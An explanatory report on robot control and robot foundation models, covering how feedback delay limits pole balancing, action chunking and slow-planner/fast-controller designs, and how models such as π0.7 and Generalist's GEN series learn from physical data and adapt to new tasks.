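Delay is more damaging when a system is unstable, because errors then grow by themselves. A drifting balloon moves twice as far in two seconds as in one, but a pole standing on someone's palm falls faster the further it leans. If the hand stays still, a small lean φ obeys

φ″ = aφ, with a = 3g / 2L

where φ″ is the angular acceleration, L is the pole's length and g is the acceleration due to gravity. For a one-metre pole, a is about 14.7 per second squared. If the pole starts at rest with a lean of one degree, it leans by about 2.2 degrees after 0.37 seconds and 23 degrees after one second.

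Kovacs, Milton and Insperger (2019), in *Virtual stick balancing*, analyse a controller that moves the base of the pole according to how far the pole was leaning, and how fast the lean was changing, a time τ earlier:

φ″(t) = aφ(t) − k₁φ(t − τ) − k₂φ′(t − τ)

The numbers k₁ and k₂ set how strongly the controller reacts to the lean and to its rate of change. If k₁ is smaller than a, gravity wins and the pole falls. If the reaction is too strong, the controller keeps pushing after the pole has come back upright, and the swings grow. As the delay increases, the range of settings between these two failures shrinks. It disappears when

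τ = √(2/a) = √(4L / 3g)

For a one-metre pole, this is 0.37 seconds. With a longer delay, no choice of k₁ and k₂ keeps the pole up.

Solved for length, the formula gives the shortest pole that such a controller can balance, L = ¾gτ². With a delay of one second, the pole must be at least 7.4 metres long. GPT-6 Astra's median delay of 31.9 seconds between an observation and its next robot action would require a pole about 7.5 kilometres long.

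People need longer poles than the formula gives. Kovacs and colleagues had 27 novices balance a simulated stick by moving a computer mouse, and added up to 0.3 seconds to the delay already caused by the person and the equipment. They measured each person's own delay by making the stick vanish for half a second and timing the first correction after it reappeared. The average was 0.27 seconds. For most participants, the shortest stick they could balance grew roughly with the square of the total delay, as the formula predicts, but it was always longer than the formula's minimum. People judge the lean imperfectly and do not move exactly as they intend. At a delay of 0.3 seconds, allowing for a 10 per cent error in k₁ raises the shortest safe length from about 0.7 metres to 1.7.

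Balancing a stick on a fingertip may involve shorter delays. *Intermittent Feedback-Control Strategy for Stabilizing Inverted Pendulum on Manually Controlled Cart* cites estimates of 0.08 to 0.22 seconds. People may also compensate for the delay by predicting where the stick is now. *Controlling stick balancing on a linear track* (Nagy, Milton and Insperger, 2023) compared simple delayed feedback with *predictor feedback*, which uses an internal model to calculate the stick's current position from the last observation and the movements made since. The limit of 0.37 seconds does not apply to predictor feedback.

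A text-derived world model could help here, because the pole's equation is in many textbooks. But a prediction is only as good as the observation it starts from. Leong and Doyle (2016), in *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing*, derive a limit that holds whatever the controller does. For a light pole watched near its top, the worst-case amplification of errors in seeing its position is at least

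e^(τ√a)

When a controller balances a one-metre pole, an error in seeing the pole's position grows about 3 times during a delay of 0.3 seconds, 46 times during one second and 2,100 times during two seconds. After two seconds, a one-millimetre error could therefore exceed two metres, which is longer than the pole. The controller needs a shorter delay, a more exact view or a longer pole, because better knowledge of physics would not remove this limit.

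The limit depends on the delay and on how quickly errors grow without correction, so a slow model can still manage a slow task. Collins's cyclist on an asteroid has time to calculate because the bicycle tips slowly in weak gravity. A cube lying on a table stays where it is, so Astra could take half a minute over each movement and still pick it up.

### Movements in chunks

Many VLAs predict a short sequence of movements at once, called a *chunk*. The robot carries out some or all of the chunk before switching to a new one. In *synchronous* execution, the robot stops at the end of each chunk while the model computes the next. In *asynchronous* execution, the model computes the next chunk while the robot is still moving.

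Asynchronous execution removes the pauses, but the robot still acts on old pictures. In an example from *JEPA-Tuner* (2026), the model predicts movements in chunks of 12, the robot carries out 8 from each chunk, and computing a chunk takes as long as 4 movements. The model starts computing the second chunk from a picture taken at step 5, while the robot carries out movements 5 to 8. The chunk's first four movements are out of date by the time it is ready, so the robot skips them and carries out movements 9 to 16. It makes movement 16 using a picture that is 11 steps old. At 20 steps a second, that is a delay of 0.55 seconds, too long to balance a one-metre pole by simple feedback.

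In *What Makes a VLA Reactive?*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) measured how this affects performance on a real robot arm. The arm, controlled by π0.5, had to pick a red cube from a conveyor belt that stood still or moved at 2.5 or 5 centimetres a second. When the arm carried out 10 movements from each chunk, synchronous versions succeeded in 20 per cent of trials and asynchronous ones in 60 to 75 per cent. In two simulated benchmarks, chunks of about one second worked best. With longer chunks, the robot kept following a plan for an object that had since moved.

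Taking new pictures more often did not always help. One version of π0.5 barely moved during the first steps of each chunk of actions. If it replanned too soon, the scene looked almost the same, so the model predicted the same slow start again and the arm stayed nearly still.

Lower latency alone did not help either. Two chunks computed from different pictures may not fit together, which makes the arm jerk as it switches between them. *Real-time chunking* prevents this. As Kadam and Parsa explain, it keeps the movements that the robot will make before the new chunk is ready, and has the model fill in the rest so that the two chunks join smoothly. In the conveyor test, this did as well as FASTER, which delivered new movements sooner but did less to smooth the join. However, *Same Path, Less Time* (2026) reports that π0.5 takes 150 milliseconds to compute a chunk, and that real-time chunking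 makes this 1.79 times as long. *JEPA-Tuner* reports that methods of this kind become much less successful when latency is high.

When Li and colleagues raised the robot's rate from 20 to 30 movements a second on the fast belt, the method with the smoothest joins succeeded in 14 of 15 trials, up from 2. The robot finished each chunk sooner, so the cube had less time to move before the next picture.

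They also compared training the model further with changing how the robot ran it. Reinforcement learning brought one version of π0.5 to between 64 and 69 per cent success across the conveyor conditions. The same version reached 71 per cent with no extra training when the robot carried out five movements from each chunk. This result on real hardware is similar to the Moving Balloon result, but it comes from one robot model and 15 to 20 trials per setting.

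### A slow planner above a fast controller

Larger vision-language models tend to follow instructions better but take longer to compute. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled Asynchronous System for Humanoids (DASH)*, avoid part of this trade-off by running two networks side by side:

1. A large vision-language model processes the picture and the instruction and outputs an internal description of the scene. It takes as long as it needs.
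2. A smaller network combines the latest available description with a new picture and the current joint positions. It computes new movements in 50 milliseconds.
3. When the large model finishes, its new description replaces the old one. The small network never waits for it.

The small network therefore has to combine an old description with a new picture. Ordinary training would not prepare it for this, so Wang and colleagues trained it on mismatched pairs, taking the large model's input from a randomly chosen earlier moment.

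When the large model grew from 0.8 to 8 billion parameters, a version that ran everything in sequence slowed from 9.7 to 4.1 control updates a second, while DASH stayed at 20. In simulation, DASH raised success by only 1.0 to 5.9 percentage points, so slow control can't have caused most of the failures there. The difference was larger on a real humanoid robot, which succeeded in 23 of 24 pick-and-place trials with DASH and 16 of 24 without it.

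Related designs differ in what the fast part does. *RAVEL* (2026) uses new pictures to refine movements while the large model is still computing. In *Acting While Understanding* (2026), the fast part replans the whole chunk at every control step. Kadam and Parsa describe AsyncVLA, a navigation system whose large model runs on a remote workstation while a small network on the robot adjusts its output. The system can tolerate communication delays of up to six seconds and reached its goal among pedestrians without a collision in 85 per cent of trials.

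The division works when the fast-changing parts of the task are simple. A fast network can follow a moving cup, but if the person wants a different cup, the robot has to wait for the large model. A reversed trading signal caused the same problem for the agent that could update only its clicks.

These designs also make it important to distinguish how often a robot receives commands from how soon it can respond to something new. Kadam and Parsa's survey gives both figures for several models, and Wang and colleagues give them for DASH:

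| Model | Time to compute new movements | Commands per second |
|---|---|---|
| π0 | 73 milliseconds | up to 50 |
| GR00T N1 | 64 milliseconds | 120 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 110 milliseconds | 25 |
| Gemini Robotics | about 250 milliseconds, end to end | 50 |
| DASH | 50 milliseconds | 20 |

The figures come from different computers and different ways of measuring, so they can't be used to rank the models. Gemini Robotics updates its arm movements 50 times a second, but takes about a quarter of a second to respond to a change in the scene. According to the pole formula, simple feedback with that delay could not balance a stick shorter than about 46 centimetres, however smoothly the arms moved.

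### Training a fast policy from a slow one

A slow model can also do its work before the task begins, by training a small network to imitate it. This is a form of *distillation*, and for a robot it goes roughly as follows:

1. Someone records situations that the robot may face.
2. The slow model chooses an action for each recording, with no time limit.
3. The small network trains until its actions match the slow model's as closely as possible.
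4. The robot runs the small network and records the new situations it gets into. The slow model chooses actions for these too, and training continues.

The last step is needed because the small network makes mistakes that the slow model would not, and these mistakes lead to situations missing from the first recordings.

A smaller network can be much faster. Kadam and Parsa's survey lists 14 milliseconds per prediction for TinyVLA, which has 1 billion parameters, and 292 milliseconds for OpenVLA, which has 7 billion. TinyVLA learned from demonstrations rather than from a larger model, but the comparison gives an idea of how much time a small network can save.

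Distillation also passes on the slow model's weaknesses. If the slow model can't line up a connector with its socket, its choices will not teach a small network to do so. Moving objects cause another problem, because a single recorded picture does not show how fast a cube is travelling. The slow model needs several pictures in a row and must choose the action that will be right after the small network's delay. Reinforcement learning, which trained the jar robot, avoids this problem because it needs no slow model to choose the right actions.

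Astra's piano program was another way for a slow model to prepare fast control. The task suited this approach because Astra had the whole score before the first note.

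## What robot models learn from physical data and carry over to new tasks

A small, fast controller has to learn its motor skills, and most robot models learn them from recordings of physical work. Recordings of one task may also help with other tasks, even on a robot with a different body. If so, each task needs fewer recordings of its own.

### How a VLA turns pictures into movements

π0.7, which the American company Physical Intelligence announced in April 2026, is a good example of how a VLA works. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe a model with two main parts and about 5 billion parameters. The *backbone* starts out as Gemma 3, a Google model that has already learned from images and text. It has 4 billion parameters and processes the camera pictures, the instruction and the robot's joint positions. The *action expert*, a smaller network with 860 million parameters, uses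 the backbone's results to produce movements.

Each training example from a robot pairs what the cameras and joint sensors recorded with the commands that followed. The model learns to predict a chunk of 50 commands, which lasts one second on most of the company's robots. In use, the robot carries out 15 or 25 of them before it switches to the next chunk.

Predicting the average of the recorded movements would not work. If an arm passes to the left of a cup in half the recordings and to the right in the other half, the average movement runs into the cup. The action expert avoids this with a method called *flow matching*. *π0.5* (2025), a paper on an earlier model from the same company, gives the formula. During training, software mixes a recorded movement a with random noise ω:

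x = τa + (1 − τ)ω

where τ is a number between 0 and 1. The action expert receives this mixture along with the backbone's results, and learns to predict ω − a, the difference between the noise and the movement. When the robot is working, π0.7's action expert starts from pure noise and removes part of the predicted difference in each of five steps, until a usable movement remains. Different noise can lead to different movements, so the arm can pass the cup on either side.

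π0.5 also writes down its next step before it moves. Given an observation o and a command l, such as "put away the dishes", it chooses a subtask s, such as "pick up the plate", and then the movements a:

π(a, s | o, l) = π(s | o, l) × π(a | o, s)

The first factor on the right represents a decision in words, and the second represents motor control. The same model does both, but the two tasks may need different training data.

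### What each kind of data adds

Physical Intelligence tested how different parts of π0.5's training data affected its performance by leaving them out. The full set included about 400 hours of recordings from wheeled, two-armed robots in about 100 homes. It also included recordings of fixed arms in other homes and of many kinds of robot in laboratories, as well as pictures and text from the web. The company then had the wheeled robots do four household jobs, such as putting dishes in a sink, in mock kitchens and bedrooms that were not in the training data.

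Leaving out either set of other robots' recordings, from fixed arms or from the laboratories, made π0.5 much worse at jobs in unfamiliar homes, and leaving out both made it worse still. Leaving out the web data made no statistically significant difference to these jobs. But in another test, where the robot had to pick up a named object, π0.5 did significantly worse without web data if the robot recordings contained no objects of that kind. It was also worse at choosing subtasks without the web data.

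The experiment is fairly small, with ten trials of each household task for each version of the model. It also doesn't show that a robot could do without web knowledge, because a VLA's backbone is trained on web data before its robot training starts.

Another experiment gives stronger evidence that robots can share motor knowledge. The researchers varied the number of places where the wheeled robots had made their recordings, from 3 to 104. With 104, the model did about as well in the mock homes as one trained on recordings from those homes. But when the researchers left out all the other kinds of data, including recordings of other robots in other places, even a model trained on recordings from the mock homes did much worse.

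π0.7's training data also include failed attempts, slow demonstrations and records of earlier models at work. Some of these came from specialist models that had each practised one job through reinforcement learning. To stop π0.7 from learning bad habits, people rated each attempt's quality from 1 to 5 and marked mistakes, and the training examples included these labels and the attempt's length. In use, the robot's instructions ask for a quality of 5 and no mistakes. Ai and colleagues trained eight versions of the model to test the labels on laundry folding, using the best 30, 50 or 80 per cent of the demonstrations or all of them. With labels, the model kept improving as worse demonstrations were added. Without labels, it could get worse.

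π0.7 can also work from pictures of what the scene should look like a few seconds later, such as a shirt with one sleeve folded in. A separate image model generates these, and its training included web images and videos filmed from people's own viewpoint. Videos can therefore contribute to a robot's skill without exact measurements of how anyone's fingers moved.

### Half a million hours

The robotics company Generalist reports a much larger collection of physical data. *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, from November 2025, describes training the GEN-0 models on 270,000 hours of manual work by people and robots in thousands of homes, warehouses and workplaces. Generalist was adding more than 10,000 hours a week, and the collection had passed half a million hours by April 2026, when the company announced GEN-1.

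The two announcements differ on where the data came from. The first mentions both robots and recording devices, but according to the second, the base GEN-0 and GEN-1 models learned only from data recorded by devices people wore, with no robot data. If that is right, GEN-1 learned about physical work from recordings of people and adapted to each robot afterwards. Generalist also trained GEN-1 from scratch on this data, whereas a VLA starts from a vision-language model.

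Generalist claims that its models follow a *scaling law*, a formula that predicts how much a model improves with more data. For a given task, the error L falls as the number of recorded movements D increases:

L(D) = (D_c / D)^α

D_c and α are constants that the company fits to its results. If α were 0.1, for example, ten times as much data would reduce the error by about 21 per cent, and each further reduction would take far more data than the last.

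Models with 1 billion parameters soon stopped benefiting from more training, while those with 6 or 7 billion kept improving. Generalist also reports that the quality and variety of the data matter more than the amount, though prediction errors differed by less than 5 per cent across the eight datasets it compared.

The L in the formula measures how well a model predicts the next movement in a recording, not how often a robot completes a task. A robot can make a different movement from the person in the recording and still succeed, or predict nearly every movement correctly and drop the object. Generalist therefore ran blind comparisons on real robots. After the same 5.6 hours of training on the task, models with more pretraining data succeeded more often. This supports the claim that general physical experience helps with particular jobs, but the company ran the tests itself, and they do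 not show that success rates follow the formula.

### How far robot data lag behind text

Shortly before GEN-0 appeared, the roboticist Ken Goldberg estimated in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”* (2025) that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view everything that a large vision-language model learns from. The largest robot dataset he knew of contained about one year of data.

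*Being-H0.5* (2026) describes a more typical collection, with 14,000 hours of data from 30 kinds of robot, some of them simulated. Converted into years of continuous recording, the figures compare as follows:

| Data | Hours | Years |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5's recordings of wheeled robots | about 400 | 0.05 |
| *Being-H0.5*'s robot data | 14,000 | 1.6 |
| GEN-0 | 270,000 | 31 |
| GEN-1 | over 500,000 | over 57 |
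| Text and images for a vision-language model | about 880 million | 100,000 |

GEN-1's data would have to grow about 1,750-fold to match Goldberg's figure. At 10,000 hours a week, that would take almost 1,700 years, though Generalist says it is collecting data faster and faster.

The gap between robot data and text differs under other measures. *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) estimates that Open X-Embodiment, a collection of robot recordings that many laboratories share, has about 1/200,000 as many tokens (the small units into which a model divides its data) as the text used for large language models. But token counts depend heavily on how a model divides images. For example, *Being-H0.5*'s robot data contain 45.7 billion tokens from images and 30 million from text.

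Goldberg's comparison also counts only video with matching robot commands, because a robot has to learn which command produces which movement. Recordings from devices on people's hands only partly meet this requirement. But nobody knows whether a general-purpose robot needs as much physical data as a language model needs text. A VLA's backbone can already recognize a plate, so the robot doesn't have to learn that from the recordings.

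Goldberg is sceptical of two common shortcuts, online video and simulation. YouTube has about 35,000 years of video, but software can't yet recover precise finger movements from it. Simulation works well for flying and walking, but he considers it unreliable for handling objects, where an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass. Simulation can still work for some contact tasks, as it did in training the jar robot's policy.

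Goldberg recommends starting with robots that combine learning with conventional engineering and can already do paid work. Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded, collected 22 years of data in four years by sorting packages. That is not far below the total for Generalist's GEN-0, but the data all come from similar jobs. *Robotics, Art, and the 100,000-Year Data Gap* (Goldberg and Euchner, 2026) discussed the data shortage again after GEN-0's release.

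### Folding shirts on a different robot

Physical Intelligence had collected most of its laundry data with small, light, two-armed robots. To test whether the skill would transfer, Ai and colleagues had π0.7 fold shirts with two UR5e industrial arms, which are longer and much heavier. The training data included other tasks on UR5e arms, but no laundry folding on them.

π0.7 completed 80 per cent of its attempts. Ten experienced human operators, who had also never folded shirts with these arms, steered them by remote control and completed 80.6 per cent. With credit for partial progress, the operators scored 90.9 per cent and π0.7 scored 85.6. The operators had spent an average of 375 hours controlling robots, so this is a demanding comparison. It compares π0.7 with people working through a remote control, however, and someone folding a shirt by hand would find it much easier.

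π0.7 adapted movements from the small robots to the larger arms. Operators of the small robots often tilted the gripper to press the cloth against the table before lifting it. On the larger arms, π0.7 gripped the cloth from straight above, which suited their shape and position better. In another task, putting a shirt in a bag, the small robot held the bag open with one arm and put the shirt in with the other. A single UR5e arm instead reached over and dropped the shirt in.

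How well a skill transferred depended on how different the robots were. After training on table-setting data from several kinds of robot, π0.5, π0.6 and π0.7 could all set a table on a robot that had provided no data for that task. When the data for a task came only from large arms and the models were tested on a small robot, π0.5 did very badly, while π0.6 and π0.7 did well. On the shirt-bagging task, where the data came from two small arms and the test used one large arm, π0.7 did much better than both earlier models.

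### Coaching a robot through an air fryer

Ai and colleagues also tested π0.7 on tasks for which they had deliberately collected no robot data. It could do some short ones immediately, such as pressing the plunger of a French press or wiping headphones with a cloth. It failed at the more complicated task of cooking a sweet potato in an air fryer when it received only the overall instruction, but it succeeded when a person coached it through each step with instructions such as "open the air fryer".

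The researchers then used the coaching sessions to train a part of the system that chooses the next instruction. With it, the robot did several such jobs without a coach, about as well as before. Nobody had to steer the robot's arms to teach it the new jobs.

Verbal instructions were enough here because π0.7 already had the motor skill for steps such as opening a drawer, so the instructions had to supply only the order of the steps. This fits Pavese's account of know-how.

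### Recombination or recall

The air-fryer result is less impressive if π0.7's training data already included something very similar. Physical Intelligence's announcement, *π0.7* (2026), describes the model's new abilities as "the first signs of compositional generalization", meaning that it combines skills from different tasks to solve a new one. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* questions this. A video in DROID, an open dataset that formed part of the training data, shows a robot arm opening an air fryer's drawer and putting a bottle inside. The new task is mostly the same, but with a sweet potato instead of a bottle.

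Physical Intelligence describes the recorded episodes as "quite different" from what its robot does in the experiment. Reports disagree on the number of relevant recordings. The Decoder mentions two of a robot closing an air fryer, plus the DROID data. BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence a hot robotics startup says its new robot brain can figure out tasks* reports two in total, one of a robot pushing an air fryer closed and the one with the bottle. It also quotes Lucy Shi, a π0.7 researcher, as saying it is "very hard to track down where the knowledge is coming from".

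Ai and colleagues acknowledge that their data are too large and varied to be sure which tasks are new. A relevant movement may appear under another label or in the background of a different task. They argue that compositional generalisation means "remixing" familiar skills, and that users benefit whether or not a task is new.

The difference matters for predicting what the robot will be able to do next, even if it doesn't matter to someone who only wants a cooked sweet potato. If π0.7 needs a close match in its data, it will fail at tasks nobody has recorded, but if it can combine distantly related pieces of that data, the number of tasks it can do will grow much faster than the number of recordings.

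Ai and colleagues removed the 20 per cent of the robot data with the most varied tasks and retrained the model. It did much worse on short, unfamiliar tasks than a model retrained without a random 20 per cent. Variety therefore helps. It could give a model more skills to combine, and it could also make the data more likely to contain a close match to the new task. A better test of these explanations would remove every recording of an air fryer, or of anything that opens like one, and then repeat the sweet potato task.

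The shirt folding is better evidence for recombination. π0.7's training data certainly included shirt folding, but a movement recorded on a small arm has the wrong joint angles and reach for a large one, so the model had to combine what it had learned about shirts from one robot with what it had learned about the UR5e arms from other tasks.

### Data without touch

In his September 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Rodney Brooks argues that robots will not become dexterous by learning from videos of people's hands, however many videos there are, because the videos leave out touch.

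He argues that machine learning succeeded with speech, images and text after engineers had put the data into a form that suited each problem. Speech systems, for example, divide sound into short slices and frequency bands, using methods that telephone engineers developed to preserve what a listener needs. People have spent a long time learning to record and transmit sounds, pictures and writing. They have no comparable way to record touch and play it back, so engineers don't know which parts of touch a robot needs.

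Human hands rely heavily on touch. Each hand has about 17,000 receptors that respond to light pressure, including about 1,000 in each fingertip. Some detect the tiny vibrations of an object beginning to slip, which a camera could easily miss. Brooks describes videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden of a woman taking a match from a box and lighting it in seven seconds. With her fingertips numbed, she fumbles, drops matches and takes about four times as long.

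She does light the match, though. The videos show how much a skilled person relies on touch, but she had learned the skill with feeling in her fingertips, so they don't show how well someone could learn it without that feeling.

Brooks points out that folding shirts is a poor test of his claim. The robot can see whether it is holding the cloth, needs little force, and can be a centimetre or more off without spoiling the fold. π0.7 also peels vegetables and operates an espresso machine using only camera images and joint positions, and these jobs are harder to dismiss. Brooks could still reply that they are a small part of what hands can do. Without force feedback, a robot can press too hard, as the frontier models did with a button.

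Generalist agrees with part of this criticism. It considers remote control a poor way to record skill because the operator feels little and reacts late, which makes the movements slow and stiff. Its own operators use light, handheld grippers that let them feel an object's weight and resistance. With these grippers, they have knitted, peeled potatoes and painted miniatures. The company argues that the recordings therefore include the quick corrections people make by feel.

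But an operator can feel forces that the device doesn't record. *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability*, a news report, describes the devices as wearable pincers that capture small movements and visual information. If a potato starts to slip, the operator may squeeze harder. A model can learn to do the same if the camera shows the slip or the pincers shift. If the operator only felt the slip, the recording shows her squeezing but not what prompted it, so the robot has no signal for when to squeeze.

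Generalist's robots can handle some delicate contact. One caught a slipping washer and nudged it into a tight foam slot, and GEN-1 packed phones with 99 per cent success after about an hour of robot data for the task. These results suggest that cameras and position data can replace touch more often than Brooks's title implies. But the company chose the tasks, and the results don't show what happens when the cameras can't see the contact.

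Some researchers are trying to record touch. Brooks describes a device from Pulkit Agrawal's group at MIT that holds a robot hand about ten centimetres from the operator's own. The robot hand copies the operator's finger movements while sensors in its fingers and palm record what it touches, and the operator feels some of the force in the joints. Brooks considers this an advance on video but still far from the human sense of touch. Researchers could test how much touch matters by training the same model with and without these readings, then giving it a task where the contact is hidden from the camera, such as seating a connector.

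### Motor knowledge and goals

Much of what these models learn applies to more than one task. When Generalist increased GEN-0's pretraining data, prediction improved on all 16 sets of tasks it tested, which included building with Lego and packing fast food. Similarly, what a model learns about walking may apply to more than one body. Ai, Dai and colleagues (2025) trained one policy on about 1,000 simulated bodies, including humanoids and robots with four or six legs, and it controlled real robots without further training.

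π0.7 often succeeds more than 90 per cent of the time at tasks in its training data, compared with 60 to 80 per cent at new tasks or new combinations of task and robot. The gap is only a rough measure of what doesn't carry over, because the tasks differ in difficulty. All the robots in these tests had simple two-fingered grippers, and transfer to a five-fingered hand could be much harder.

A model could also learn motor skills that apply across tasks but remain tied to the goals in its training recordings. When Physical Intelligence's robots cleared tables for the training data, they put rubbish in a bin and dishes in a tub. Ai and colleagues instructed π0.7 to do the opposite and throw away the dishes. Earlier models struggled with this, partly because they tended to copy the recorded behaviour, but π0.7 did much better. It could also move food from a microwave to a fridge when its training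 data showed only the reverse, though it needed generated pictures of the intended result for this.

Picking up a plate takes the same skill whether the plate ends up in the tub or the bin. Much of the motor knowledge for everyday tasks with simple grippers seems to be reusable in this way, so an agent can apply it to many goals, including ones nobody had in mind when recording the data.

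## How much training one more skill needs

Robots can reuse much of what they learn from physical data, but most still need some training before they can do a new task well. *Motor pretraining* is training on large amounts of physical interaction data before anyone has chosen a particular task, and the same pretraining can serve many later tasks. *Adaptation* is the extra training that one new task then needs, including data, practice and computation. The amount needed depends heavily on the success rate required. A robot may learn to open a jar some of the time after a few seconds of training, but need far more to open it nearly every time.

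### Counting demonstrations

Researchers usually compare robot models either without fine-tuning or after fine-tuning on a benchmark's full set of demonstrations. In *How Many Demonstrations Does a VLA Need?*, Chand and Villa Floran (2026) point out that neither result shows how many demonstrations it takes to adapt a model. They fine-tuned six vision-language-action models (VLAs) on different numbers of demonstrations and tested them in more than 550,000 simulated episodes. Two were Physical Intelligence's π0 and π0.5, and four were successive versions of NVIDIA's GR00T.

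The tasks came from LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with four suites of ten tasks each. In the Spatial suite, the tasks differ in how the objects are laid out, while each task in the Long suite has several stages. The researchers counted demonstrations for a whole suite, so 50 demonstrations means about five per task. These are the success rates on the Spatial suite:

| Model | 10 demonstrations | 25 | 50 | All 432 |
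|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 49.0% | 75.0% | 94.2% | 97.2% |
| π0 | 9.2% | 35.8% | 63.0% | 97.7% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 12.5% | 44.8% | 73.0% | 98.8% |
| GR00T N1.6 | 1.0% | 4.5% | 30.8% | 97.2% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 0.5% | 27.5% | 60.5% | 97.2% |

π0.5 did better with 25 demonstrations than π0 did with 50, although the two were almost equal with all 432. The difference was larger on the Long suite, where π0.5 reached 63.5 per cent with 25 demonstrations and π0 only 49.8 per cent with 100. π0.5 also needed less computation. With the full Spatial data, it reached 80 per cent success after 400 training steps, compared with 2,000 for π0. The two models have the same architecture and differ mainly in their pretraining, so better pretraining is the most likely reason.

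More capable models did not always need fewer demonstrations to adapt, however. NVIDIA reports that each new GR00T model does better zero-shot than the one before, and the later ones had more pretraining data. Yet on three of the four suites, N1.5 did better than the newer N1.6 and N1.7 at every number of demonstrations tested. The newer models were slightly ahead only on the Long suite.

Chand and Villa Floran looked for one possible cause by fine-tuning only the part of each model that produces movements and leaving its vision-language part unchanged. On the Long suite, this reduced π0.5's success rate from 98 to 47 per cent, while the rates of the three newer GR00T models changed by no more than about six percentage points. NVIDIA had kept the vision-language part of the GR00T models mostly fixed during pretraining, whereas Physical Intelligence had trained both parts of π0.5 together.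 How a model is pretrained may therefore affect how much of it has to change for each new task, but the two families also differ in data, size and design.

The results look slightly better than they should because Chand and Villa Floran tested several versions of each model during fine-tuning and reported the best one. Small differences may also be due to chance, as π0 did no better on one suite with 25 demonstrations than with 15. Most importantly, all the experiments were in simulation.

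*TANDEM* (Sahoo, Ji and colleagues, 2026) reports a university test of a version of π0.5 on a real robot arm. The researchers collected 20 demonstrations for each of five household tasks with several stages. In one, the robot had to move bread off the lid of a box, open the box and put the bread inside. Before fine-tuning, the model completed none of the tasks, though it achieved about a third of the individual stages. Afterwards, it completed the full tasks in 60 per cent of trials on average.

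Sahoo and colleagues also tried larger numbers of demonstrations on one of these tasks, putting three bread rolls on a plate and covering them with a cloth. The success rate was 45 per cent with 20 demonstrations, 75 per cent with 40, 80 per cent with 60 and 75 per cent with 80. Each figure comes from only 20 trials, so the last two differ by a single success, but adding more of the same demonstrations seems to have stopped helping.

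The time a person spends on each demonstration also depends on how it is collected. In Sahoo's system, planning software did the ordinary picking and placing, and a person steered the robot only when it had to spread the cloth. Each demonstration took about 13 seconds of the person's time, compared with about 37 seconds when the person steered throughout.

### What pretraining saves

Without motor pretraining, the data for a single task may not be enough. *SWAM* (2026) compared a model with no pretraining to models pretrained on up to about 90,000 hours of video. The model with no pretraining never completed a real-robot task, even in the easier versions.

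Generalist reports a similar comparison for its own models. Each result for GEN-1 required about one hour of robot data for the task:

| Task | GEN-0 design, no pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuum cleaners | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |
| Average | 19% | 64% | 99% |

The first two columns give the clearest evidence that pretraining helps, because they compare the same kind of model with and without it. GEN-1 had more pretraining than GEN-0, but Generalist had also improved its algorithms and added reinforcement learning and human guidance, so pretraining may explain only part of the improvement from 64 to 99 per cent. These are Generalist's own results on tasks it selected, and it says some other tasks did not reach 99 per cent. The averages match the company's headline figures, which therefore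 seem to be based on just three tasks.

Pretraining may help more on tasks that require precision. *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) compares a robot model given extra pretraining with one that wasn't. Both always succeeded at taking a toy carrot out of a pot, but the model with extra pretraining stacked cubes in 90 per cent of trials and the other in 60 per cent. Each task had ten trials, so the difference in cube stacking was only three successes.

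### Learning from a few seconds of movement

In August 2026, Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* described a model that can attempt a new task after a single example, without further training. GEN-1.5 takes in the last 30 seconds of video and sensor data. To teach it a task, someone puts a 3 to 12 second recording, containing both images and movements, into that 30-second window. The model then controls the robot as if it were continuing from the recording. Language models can use examples in a similar way, as when a user shows one question and its answer before asking another.

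Generalist tested GEN-1.5 on ten short tasks, including opening zips, taking money out of a wallet and opening jars. Given one example, the model succeeded 59 per cent of the time on average. After ten training steps on five minutes of data (about 50 demonstrations) for each task, the average rose to 83 per cent. On one task, it succeeded 66.5 per cent of the time after a single training step on one minute of data. Robot models have typically needed tens of thousands of training steps to learn a new task.

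Unlike written instructions, these recordings contain movements in the form the model produces. But an example made GPT-6 Astra do worse, perhaps because it had less training in physical movement.

Ten training steps changed GEN-1.5's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, by less than 0.15 per cent. Generalist takes this as evidence that the model already had most of the knowledge it needed.

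That description raises the same doubt as π0.7's air-fryer task. Generalist did not deliberately include the test tasks in the pretraining data, but the people who recorded that data may well have opened jars and zips. If so, the test measures how little training GEN-1.5 needs to relearn an ordinary movement, and an unusual one could need much more.

Generalist concludes that a model with enough pretraining needs negligible further training to adapt to a new task. Its results support this for short tasks at modest success rates, although the company chose the tasks and ran the tests itself. It also says that skills learned from a single example break down more easily than those learned through fine-tuning.

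### Learning from one human video

A video of someone's hands is easier to make than a recording of movements, but it does not include commands for a robot. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HOST*, trained a system that can nevertheless use such a video to attempt a task it has not practised. The system works in three stages:

1. It estimates how far the robot has got through the task in the video.
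2. It predicts what the robot's own cameras should see next if the robot follows the video.
3. It chooses movements that should produce that view.

The first stage is needed because people and robots work at different speeds. Ten seconds into a task, a person may already have opened a box while the robot is still reaching for it. A version of HOST that received the whole video at once, without this matching, succeeded in 21 per cent of trials, compared with 62 per cent for the full system.

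The best ordinary robot model given only a written instruction succeeded in about 17 per cent of trials. Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned three such models on demonstrations of each task. With 50 demonstrations, the best reached 56 per cent, and collecting the data and training the models took 4.0 to 4.9 hours per task. Recording a video for HOST took 29 seconds on average. The comparison may favour HOST somewhat, because the researchers fine-tuned the three models by adjusting only a small set of added weights.

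HOST's 29 seconds also depend on extensive earlier training. The system had learned from 193,462 recordings of robot movements across 229 tasks, and from 5,847 human videos paired with robot recordings of the same task. When the researchers left out the first stage of this training, which used only robot recordings, the system did poorly.

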